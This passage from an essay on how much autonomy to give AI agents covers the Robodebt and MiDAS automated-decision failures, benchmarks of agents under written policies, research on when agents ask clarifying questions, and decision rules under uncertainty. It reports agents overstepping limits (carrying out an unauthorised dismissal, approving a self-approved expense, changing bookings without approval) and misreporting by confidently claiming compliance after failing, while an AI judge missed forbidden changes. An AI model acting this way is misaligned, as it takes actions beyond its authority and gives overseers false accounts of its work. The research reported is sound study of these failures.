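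People did have chances to step in. Tribunals struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases while the scheme kept running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. A lower autonomy level, with an official approving each letter, would have helped only if that official had been willing to question the method.

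### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases. The agency was short of money and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. The system searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Some arose because a formula spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or chose certain answers, the system determined that they had committed fraud. Penalties could reach four times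 the alleged overpayment. MiDAS also reopened old claims, some from as early as 2007.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and that 93% of the findings the state had so far reviewed were wrong. The 93% is not an error rate for all 53,633 cases, because it covers only findings that no person had checked before the state's review, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, which puts the number the state had confirmed as false at more than 20,000. The state auditor also found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, but many innocent people missed the deadline to appeal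 because the agency's notices in 2014 were so poor.

The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds, but lawmakers complained that families had already lost homes or gone bankrupt, according to Michigan Building Trades. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that the claimants could also receive damages, according to Michigan Public (2022), and the Michigan Attorney General (2022) settled the case for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The lawyers identified about 8,100 people who qualified, out of about 40,000 whom the system had accused, according to the AI Incident Database. The number is this low mainly because the settlement covers only people who lost money or property on or after 9 March 2015. The settlement comes to about $2,500 per qualifying person before legal fees.

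Observability failed here too, because fraud requires an intention to deceive and no database records intentions. MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as a substitute for intent. The rule "No reply within ten days means fraud" covers every case and needs only a calendar, so its coverage and observability are excellent, but its fit is terrible. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the system's conclusions. Such a check might have caught many errors in Michigan, unlike in Australia, because a caseworker could have telephoned the claimant.

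Both systems were ordinary programs that ran fixed calculations, not AI agents in the modern sense. Neither could read a letter, ask for a payslip or detect an absurd result. An agent built on a language model could do all of these things if its principal let it. But the designers made the basic mistake, which was to replace a fact nobody had with one that was easy to get, and they could give an agent the same instruction. Both systems would have done well in a test of whether they carried out their instructions, so good rule-following isn't enough to justify wide authority. Because each program applied one method to every file, a single bad substitution affected tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

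### Agents under written policies

Another problem is that modern agents do not always follow their rules. The best-known test of this is τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in 2024. An agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, has a written company policy to obey, and can change records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct result. Researchers report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt and the share it completes every time over several attempts. The second number matters more to a company with thousands of customers.

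*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 507 tasks, including 100 in car insurance, and ran each task twenty times. Claude Opus 5, the best model in single attempts, succeeded 66.5% of the time and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed almost none of them twenty times out of twenty (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). The failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks, which is fairly good news for a principal, who can find the dependable tasks by repeated testing and delegate those. Even so, twenty successes out of twenty are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

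Car insurance was the hardest of the five business areas, with an average success rate of 33% across fourteen models, compared with 59% for retail. Most failures in the benchmark involved tools. A lookup or an update failed, and the agent either did not recover or continued as if it had worked.

Other tests use other kinds of rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Defu Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on customer-relations work in nine areas of business. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 700 linked documents from a fictional bank, and Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports later scores. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) used expert-written company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, with details changed for every task so that no agent could rely on memory. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists newer results. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests a simpler task, working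 out the taxes and benefits of 100 American households.

| Test | What the model has to follow | Best score in one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyBench (PolicyEngine) | US tax and benefit rules | 95.0% (GPT-6 Sol) | – |
| CRM-Agent-Bench (Cao) | Rules for each of 555 business tasks | 83.6% | – |
| ThinkingBox (Li and colleagues) | Policies of about 900 to 3,700 words | 66.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 47.5% over 20 attempts |
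| HANDBOOK.md (Surge AI) | Handbooks of 20 to 124 pages | 52.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | – |
| τ-knowledge (Sierra) | 698 linked documents | 37.4% (GPT-5.5) | 20.6% over 4 attempts |

Different models took different tests, so the rows do not form a ranking, and some of these scores will soon be out of date. In HANDBOOK.md the top score rose from 36.2% in July 2026 to 52.3% within months. But there is a large gap between scores for working out an amount from given facts, as in PolicyBench, and scores for carrying out a job under a long policy. Working out an amount is similar to applying the windscreen schedule, and an ordinary program is better still for that kind of problem. PolicyEngine marks the models against the output of such a program.

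Trouble finding the right page explains only part of the gap. When researchers gave the agents in τ-knowledge the relevant documents, the best score was still about 40%. Panavas and colleagues found that agents often located the rule and then broke it. In one task, the handbook allowed a dismissal only with written authorisation from either of two named people. When a vice-president who was neither of them emailed an order to dismiss someone immediately, GPT-5.5 carried it out. In one run, it did so after searching for the authorisation and finding none. In another task, a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who he was, wrongly concluded that he was the finance controller, and cleared the payment.

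These results count against the first premise of the matching rule, that agents decide well in rule-bound problems. They don't show that the principal should use people instead, because the scores compare models only with one another, not with employees who have the same handbook and inbox. Training can also improve results quickly. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a hotel booking that an agent was allowed to change only with a manager's approval. The model Qwen3.8-27B changed it without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After a short course of reinforcement learning on other tasks, with rewards for correct final records, it left the booking alone all 20 times. The number of tasks it completed on every attempt rose from 38 to 107 out of 507, so it was still unreliable on most of them.

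An agent's own report is poor evidence that it followed the rules. In nearly every failed run in HANDBOOK.md, the agent confidently reported at the end that it had followed the handbook. Having a second AI model read the transcript may not help much either. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, looked at eleven episodes in which an agent had made a forbidden change to a database. An AI judge passed at least ten of them, while a simple program that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all eleven.

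Agents sometimes appear to disobey a policy because its text is ambiguous. Hongliu Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline and retail policies in a later version of τ-bench and found 17 places where the text supports more than one action. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but doesn't address a passenger who cancels and books a different flight. Some agents offered this and others refused. On the seven airline tasks with such gaps, three models succeeded in 37% of attempts, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks. The lower score is partly an artefact, because the test accepts only one reading, but each model's behaviour also became less consistent from one attempt to the next. These gaps are examples of Hart's open texture, in a test whose designers had treated each task as having one right answer.

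The retail policy also had gaps, but they did no damage. For example, it was unclear whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it, but the shop's software rejected any further change, so no agent could cancel a modified order. The airline's software let the agent decide who was eligible for cancellation and compensation. Cao cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the airline's more complicated policy because there are only two domains, but Panavas and colleagues also recommend putting hard limits in the tools rather than relying on the agent's reading of a document. An insurer could do this for the windscreen claims by having its payment system reject any sum that is not on the schedule, whatever the agent concludes.

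## Ambiguity as unclear instructions and as conflicting readings

The matching rule places ambiguous problems between rule-bound and uncertain ones, as if ambiguity were one thing that a problem has more or less of. But the word covers two situations. Sometimes an instruction leaves out something that the person who gave it could supply. At other times informed people read the same situation differently, or want different outcomes, and no further fact will settle the matter. (Decision theorists mean a third thing, unknown probabilities, which Daniel Ellsberg illustrated with urns holding coloured balls in unknown proportions.)

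The claim for the ruined floor can involve either kind of ambiguity. Suppose the insurer's managers decided years ago that a leak counts as sudden if the householder had no way of noticing it, but nobody told the agent. The clause is then an unclear instruction. The agent can ask the claims manager, who will tell it to pay.

Suppose instead that the managers decided nothing lasting more than a week is sudden. The agent and the householder both know this, but the householder thinks it absurd, since the pipe gave way in an instant and only the damage took nine days. Everyone agrees on when the pipe failed and how much water came out, but the two sides have conflicting readings of "sudden". The agent works for the insurer, and if it asks the claims manager again, it will get the insurer's reading again.

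Researchers who test agents mostly study unclear instructions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides these into requests with several valid readings and requests that lack information the agent needs to succeed. In both cases the user usually has the answer, so the agent can resolve the ambiguity by asking.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask a question when *p* × *L* > *k*, where *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *k* is the loss from taking up someone's time with the question.

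Suppose the agent thinks the insurer would want to pay for the floor, with a 20% chance of being wrong, and a mistaken payment costs $4,000. Guessing has an expected loss of $800. A question costs about $10 in the claims manager's time, so the agent should ask, even if the chance of error were only 1%. The agent may also wonder whether to address the householder by first name. It is much less sure about this than about the payment, with a 50% chance of being wrong, but it should guess because a mistake costs perhaps a dollar.

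*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula. The agent calculates what its best action is worth now, then what its best action would be worth on average after hearing the answer, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. The value of the question is the second figure minus the first. The simple formula is the special case in which the answer always reveals the right choice. If the claims manager would say "it depends" half the time, the question about the floor is worth $400 instead of $800.

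Dong and colleagues tried this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with different penalties for asking a question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, resembles the matching rule because it depends on how unsure the agent is and not on how bad a mistake would be. People may already weigh both. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

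The agent could also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the managers' ruling on hidden leaks is in the insurer's files, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the ruling is in the files, so the chance of success falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third. If a search costs $2 and a success saves a $10 question, searching is worthwhile only while the chance of success is above 20%. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the agent should search up to twice and ask if both searches fail.

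Deciding whether to ask is different when several agents share one busy person, because each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of questions based on each task alone is always optimal. They also find that an agent with other work can be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. When staff are short, OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can adjust the point at which its customer-service agents pass a case to a person. The right amount of autonomy can therefore change with staff availability, even when the instructions are equally clear.

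All of this requires the agent to estimate *p*, so it must first notice that it is guessing. It also needs a sensible value for *L*, which is hard to set when a mistake would be irreversible. Separate theories cover when agents should ask for help in that case.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 500 GitHub reports of software problems, leaving out much of the detail. Another model played the user and answered questions using the full report. When the researchers required Claude Sonnet 4 to ask questions, its success rate was 89% of its rate with full reports.

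The researchers then mixed full and shortened reports and told the agents only that they could ask questions. Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the shortened reports. This fell to 18% when the researchers told it that asking questions was critical to success. With the same stronger wording, Llama 3.1 asked questions about nearly every report, including 93% of the full ones, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

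Two studies from Scale AI tested later models. Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from each task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Full information | Gaps, no way to ask | Gaps, with a way to ask |
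|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 (Pu and colleagues) | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Software, GPT-5.2 (Pu and colleagues) | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Pu and colleagues) | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 (Trinh and colleagues) | 90.7% | near 0 | 39.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 (Trinh and colleagues) | 69.1% | near 0 | 9.4% |

In Pu and colleagues' software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and gained a lot, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. The drop in the last two rows is steep partly because Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could pass only by closing every gap, so an agent that finds three gaps out of four still fails. Noticing a gap isn't always enough. In 45% of one class of its failures, Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

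Many of these gaps appear only after work begins. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A principal who takes questions only at the start would miss most of them. In other work, early questions can still uncover many missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each worth at least $4,000. Of the requirements that clients left out of their first request but disclosed later, about 69% came out in the first quarter of the original conversation.

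Agents in SWE-Clar were told to question a simulated client first, then build the software alone. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks. It scored 87.5% on separate questions about what the client wanted, so some of its failures probably came from how it built the software rather than how it questioned the client.

In other tests, models asked fewer and worse questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

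Asking more questions does not always help. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a strategy of asking for clarification took 4.2 turns on a set of ambiguous questions and reached 59.8% accuracy, while models with no special strategy took 1.9 turns and reached 63.5%. Agents do adjust how often they ask, at least when they are told how much a question burdens the user. In one test by Pu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told that the user was ready to answer. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained less from them.

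In everyday use, agents seem to stop for clarification more often as tasks get harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

The most worrying result is that when the limits on what an agent may do are unclear, it often finishes the task but breaks them. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the background or the limits were vague or absent, and ran them 20,160 times. Unclear goals cut the share of tasks completed by 57 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. Unclear limits cut it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell by 73 points.

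Some of that fall is unavoidable, since a person would also break a restriction that nobody had mentioned. But the fall also shows why final approval is a weak defence. A claims manager reading a plausible finished letter has no reason to suspect that the agent took the medical details from a file it should not have opened. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would allow much of the unfinished work to be completed but prevent few of the violations. The principal has to state the limits, or build them into the tools, because agents seldom ask about them.

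These experiments partly support the matching rule's first premise, since agents do much worse when instructions are unclear. But like the tests on written policies, they don't compare agents with people. An experienced claims handler may handle the leak better than the agent just by remembering what the managers decided, and the insurer could close that gap by writing the decision down. Agents can also learn to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding questions about information that was actually missing and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software tasks.

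### When more information does not help

In management research, *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel, 1986) distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of information, from equivocality, the existence of several conflicting interpretations of a situation. Managers facing uncertainty know what to ask and need the answer, but when a situation is equivocal they may not agree on what the question is, and new data can give each side more support for its own interpretation.

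Daft and Lengel recommend rules, forms and numerical reports for reducing uncertainty, because these supply missing facts. For equivocality they recommend "rich" media, above all face-to-face meetings, where people can respond at once, notice hesitation and change how they see the problem. Suppose the insurer's finance director sees slow leaks as a cost to control, while its head of sales sees them as a chance to win customers' loyalty. An agent that sends both of them an excellent report on the cost of leaks has dealt with their uncertainty, but they may still disagree about what the figures are for. A conversation with a modern agent is richer than a printed report and might help each of them understand the other, but they would still have to reach agreement themselves.

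Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy, sorts the same problems by asking whether there are good grounds for the probabilities, and whether it is clear what the possible outcomes are and how to compare them. The answers give four conditions, shown here with the insurer's cases.

| | Outcomes clear | Outcomes unclear or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Good grounds for probabilities** | Risk: past claims show how often windscreens crack and what they cost | Ambiguity: the floor is certainly ruined, but people disagree about what kind of event ruined it |
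| **Poor grounds for probabilities** | Uncertainty: the new battery may catch fire, but nobody knows how often | Ignorance: the battery may do some harm that nobody has thought of |

Ambiguity in this sense can remain even when every outcome is certain. What decision theorists call ambiguity falls under uncertainty in Stirling's scheme, so two people can use the same word for different things and believe they agree. In the STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling warns that interested parties have strong incentives to choose the assumptions that produce the number they prefer. An agent that reports a "73% probability that the leak was gradual" would hide a dispute about what "gradual" means behind a figure that looks like a measurement.

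The International Risk Governance Council, which advises on how societies should handle risks, uses similar categories to recommend who should be involved in handling a risk. Under its revised framework (IRGC, 2017), the responsible agency can handle simple risks with its own staff. Complex risks, such as failures of critical infrastructure, also require outside experts. Uncertain risks, such as those of synthetic biology, require the affected groups as well, and ambiguous risks require the wider public too.

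The council also divides ambiguity into two types. It is interpretative when people draw different meanings from the same findings, as when two engineers agree on the facts about the pipe but disagree about whether a nine-day leak counts as slow. It is normative when people disagree about what is tolerable. Both engineers might call the leak slow and still argue about whether an insurer should refuse a claim from someone who could not have known about it.

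Stirling describes ambiguity as even less tractable than uncertainty, and the council's scheme involves the most people when a problem is ambiguous. The matching rule instead puts ambiguous problems in the middle and uncertain ones at the far end. That order makes sense if "ambiguous" means an unclear instruction, which one question may fix, but much less sense if it means conflicting readings. Cynefin doesn't resolve this, because it sorts problems by cause and effect. Simon Fraser University's *Cynefin* notes that another management framework, the Stacey matrix, considers how far people agree as well as how certain they are.

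### Competence or the right to decide

The risk of bad decisions may not be a lasting reason, on its own, to keep an AI agent from settling such disputes. An agent that has read every published ruling on water damage might predict the ombudsman's next decision better than a claims handler can, and treat similar householders more consistently. Such disputes may also have clearer right answers than they appear to, since courts in many countries interpret ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it. The claims handler has no special standing to settle them either, being unelected and paid by the insurer.

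The other reason is that nobody has given the agent the right to decide. When people want different outcomes, they share no standard of accuracy that a better model could meet. They accept a decision because they accepted the procedure, could put their case and can hold someone to account. An agent that correctly predicts 95% of the ombudsman's rulings still lacks the ombudsman's authority, and the ombudsman may change their mind after hearing from the householder. If the insurer relied on predictions and no disputes reached the ombudsman, there would be no new rulings to correct the agent.

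For conflicting readings, the argument from legitimacy seems stronger, but it gives little support to the matching rule. An autonomy level divides a decision between the agent and its principal, here the insurer. If the insurer moves the agent from level 5 to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, a claims handler approves the refusal before it goes out, but the householder has no more say than before. The householder objects that the insurer is judging its own case, which would be equally true if it used no AI. Two parties who freely agree to accept an agent's ruling, as people sometimes agree to toss a coin, give that ruling some legitimacy even though no person made it, but a clause deep in an insurance policy would be a poor substitute for such an agreement.

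The insurer therefore can't choose an autonomy level just from knowing that a problem is ambiguous. If the agent doesn't know how the managers read "sudden", the insurer can leave it with a high level of autonomy, give it a quick way to reach the claims manager, and record each answer so that it doesn't have to ask about the next hidden leak. If the householder disputes the managers' reading, recording it more clearly won't resolve the dispute. The insurer could then let the agent pay disputed claims below a certain sum on its own, since few householders will contest a payment, but not refuse any on its own. Every refusal would go to a reviewer whom the insurer does not control.

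## Knightian uncertainty and the rules for deciding under it

The matching rule gives an agent the least authority over problems like the new home battery, where nobody can give a well-founded probability of a claim. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each published a book arguing that such problems differ from ordinary gambles. Knight used "risk" for chances that people can calculate, as with dice, or measure from many similar cases. For example, a champagne maker who knows what share of bottles burst each year can treat the breakages as a regular cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations with no similar cases to count, such as launching a new kind of business. Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and later gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years.

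Knight believed that businesses could insure against risk but had to bear uncertainty themselves, and that profit was their reward for bearing it. On this view, an insurer that covers the battery acts like an entrepreneur.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, proposed in 1926 to measure a person's degree of belief by the bets that person would accept. Suppose an underwriter thinks $30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if any of the new batteries catches fire this year, and $80 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if none does. Someone could sell the underwriter both tickets for $110. Exactly one ticket will pay $100, so the underwriter loses $10 whatever happens. To avoid a guaranteed loss, the underwriter must set two prices that add up to $100, just as the probabilities of fire and no fire add up to one.

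The American statistician Leonard Savage went further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), proving that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of postulates chooses as if they assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and maximised expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction. If they are right, the matching rule loses its last category, because the battery is a gamble like any other, with a probability that rests on thin evidence.

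The ticket argument has a gap because it assumes that the underwriter would buy and sell at the same price. An underwriter who would pay at most $20 for the fire ticket and sell it for at least $40 can also avoid a sure loss, without revealing a single probability.

Ellsberg, then at RAND, attacked Savage's postulates. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

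| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, because they know 30 balls win in bet 1, and prefer bet 4 to bet 3, because they know 60 balls win in bet 4. No set of probabilities fits both choices. If *R*, *B* and *Y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means *R* > *B*. Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means *B* + *Y* > *R* + *Y*, so *B* > *R*. A dislike of risk can't explain this, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

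Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same on both bets. One of Savage's postulates, the sure-thing principle, therefore requires people to ignore the yellow balls, and anyone who does will choose bets 1 and 3 or bets 2 and 4. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that many reasonable people do not want to follow the postulates in this case, and that their behaviour is still "deliberate and orderly".

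Decision theorists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Later experiments found it to be far from universal. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the known odds at which people valued a bet as highly as one on an undisclosed mix of colours. The assumption that people treat the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their answers better than rival theories did, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), people divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in only one of three states. They knew that one state had a probability of one third, but they didn't know the probabilities of the other two. Their choices fitted expected utility about as well as when they knew all the odds, but individuals differed widely. People therefore don't share a single attitude to unknown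 probabilities that an AI agent could copy.

### Small worlds and unlisted outcomes

Ellsberg's gambler knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow and what each colour pays, and lacks only the probabilities. The insurer may know less, because the battery could cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Stirling calls this condition ignorance.

Savage knew about this limit. The theory applies to what Savage called a small world, a simplified picture in which someone has already listed the possible states, the available actions and the results. Savage admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering everything that might happen. For the battery, the smallest useful world has two states, fire and no fire. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, call whatever the list leaves out the residual state. They quote the economist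 Mark Machina's advice to people who expect the unexpected, to add a last item such as "none of the above", with a very ill-defined consequence. Including that item makes a policy hard to price, because nobody can say how large the loss would be.

The British statistician Simon French has connected small worlds with Cynefin in several papers. French (2012) proposed using Cynefin to choose a method of analysis. In clear and complicated problems, people understand causes well enough to build a model and estimate its probabilities from data. In complex problems, they can name possible causes but can't yet say which small world to build. They may do better with exploratory methods, or by analysing several scenarios separately. The insurer could build one model in which batteries catch fire independently and another in which a single manufacturing defect causes hundreds of fires.

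French is a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, French (2026) argues against the classic Bayesian position, stated by Dennis Lindley, that people should describe all their uncertainty with probabilities. French would "dearly like it to be true", but a model's probabilities hold only inside the model, and French thinks nobody can put a number on how well the model matches the world.

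Cynefin's domains don't correspond exactly to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Nobody can predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but anyone can know the odds. With Ellsberg's urn, the cause of every result is obvious, but the odds are unknown until someone counts the balls. A principal who has placed a problem in the complex domain still has to find out how much is known about its probabilities.

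### Uncertainty in degrees

People's knowledge usually falls somewhere between Knight's two categories of known odds and unknown odds. An engineer who puts the yearly chance of a battery fire between 4% and 5% knows more than one who puts it between 1% and 10%, and observing a hundred batteries in service for a year would narrow either range. The insurer would expect one fire among them if the chance were 1%, and ten if it were 10%.

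Psychologists have treated uncertainty as a quantity too. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a model by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth in which *θ*, a number from 0 to 1, measures how ambiguous the odds are, and *β* measures a person's attitude to ambiguity. Someone whose best guess is *p* acts as if the probability were *p* + *θ*(1 − *p* − *p*^*β*). If *θ* and *β* are both 0.5, a 50% guess counts as only about 40%, which would explain why a person prefers an urn with known odds of 50%.

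Dominitz and Manski give each state a degree of membership, between 0 and 1, in the set of possible states, whereas standard theory treats a state as either possible or not. They borrow the term "membership" from fuzzy set theory. The degrees need not add up to one, so an analyst can take a newly suggested danger more seriously without taking the old ones less seriously. Dominitz and Manski don't yet know whether decision-makers would find this useful, and it isn't obvious how an underwriter would tell a membership of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

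If uncertainty comes in degrees, the matching rule needs to lower autonomy by degrees too, and someone has to decide how wide a range of probabilities is too wide. That decision can't depend on width alone. The ranges 1% to 5% and 4% to 8% are equally wide, but if the insurer breaks even at 6%, only the second leaves any doubt about whether to sell the policy.

### Three rules for one policy

Suppose the insurer would charge $6,000 a year to cover a battery and pay $100,000 for a fire. Its engineers put the yearly chance of a claim, *p*, between 0.01 and 0.10 and cannot narrow it further. Before running costs, the expected profit on a policy is 6,000 − 100,000*p*, which ranges from a gain of $5,000 to a loss of $4,000. The insurer can accept all the business the manufacturer offers, half of it or none.

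Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that theorists broadly agree that the first step is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. That doesn't help here, because accepting everything is best if the chance of a claim is 1% and refusing everything is best if it is 10%. The insurer still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining options. In the definitions below, *w*(*c*, *p*) is the expected profit from option *c* if the chance of a claim is *p*.

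- **Expected value with a best guess.** Pick one probability *p*\* and choose the option with the highest *w*(*c*, *p*\*).
- **Maxmin expected utility.** Find each option's lowest expected profit over all the probabilities in the range, min *w*(*c*, *p*), and choose the option for which this figure is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published this rule in 1989. In its general form it uses utility, which may value money unevenly, in place of profit.
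- **Minimax regret.** The regret of an option at a given *p* is the profit from the best option at that *p* minus the profit from the option chosen. Find each option's largest regret over the range and choose the option for which this figure is smallest. Savage suggested the rule in 1951.

The table gives the results per policy offered.

| Business accepted | Profit if *p* = 0.01 | Profit if *p* = 0.10 | Profit at the midpoint, *p* = 0.055 | Largest regret |
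|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $5,000 | −$4,000 | $500 | $4,000 |
| Half | $2,500 | −$2,000 | $250 | $2,500 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |

If the insurer uses the midpoint as its best guess, it accepts all the business. Under maxmin it declines, because every other option could lose money. Under minimax regret it accepts half. Per policy offered, it then misses out on $2,500 of profit if fires are rare and loses $2,000 if they are common.

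*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two cautious rules, which agree only in special cases. Maxmin compares options by their worst expected result, while minimax regret compares them by how far they could fall short of the best available option. Under maxmin, if the range ran from 0.1% to 6.1%, the insurer would still decline, giving up a possible $5,900 per policy to avoid a possible loss of $100. An older version, Abraham Wald's maximin, can be applied to the worst single outcome instead of the worst probability. An insurer that used it this way would never sell a policy, since any customer might claim.

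Maxmin is the only one of the three rules that produces the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn. Under maxmin, bet 1 beats bet 2 because it is worth $33 on average whatever the mix, while bet 2 could be worth nothing. Bet 4 beats bet 3 because it is worth $67 on average whatever the mix, while bet 3 could be worth as little as $33. The two bets in each pair are equally good under minimax regret, and also under a best guess of 30 black and 30 yellow balls.

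### What the rules leave to the principal

A spreadsheet could apply any of these rules, so the arithmetic is no reason to keep an AI agent away from the battery. But someone first has to choose the rule, the range and the options, and each choice can change the answer.

Suppose the engineers raise the top of the range from 10% to 12%. The midpoint becomes 6.5%, where the insurer loses $500 per policy, so it switches from accepting everything to refusing everything. A statistician could reasonably object that the middle of a range of small probabilities is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. Here that is about 3.5%, and by that measure the insurer should still accept everything.

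The choice of which options to list matters most under minimax regret. If whoever draws up the list leaves out "half", the largest regret is $4,000 for accepting all the business and $5,000 for accepting none, so the insurer accepts all of it. If the list allows any fraction, the best choice is to accept five ninths of the business, with a largest regret of about $2,222.

Degrees of membership can also change the answer. If the engineers give the 1% rate full membership and the 10% rate half membership, Dominitz and Manski's weighted version of minimax regret halves any regret at 10%. With only those two rates, the largest weighted regret is $2,000 for accepting all the business and still $2,500 for accepting half, so the insurer should accept all of it. Dominitz and Manski find that such weights work well with expected value and minimax regret but often fail their tests of reasonableness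 with maximin.

In their paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory takes the decision-maker's goals as given and does not rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. They argue that intelligence lies in drawing up a realistic list of states, neither so short that it assumes things nobody knows nor so long that it ignores good evidence. They doubt that current machine learning will do this better than people when important data are missing. But they concede that "realistic" has no agreed meaning and that researchers disagree about which assumptions to make, so people don't have a reliable method either.

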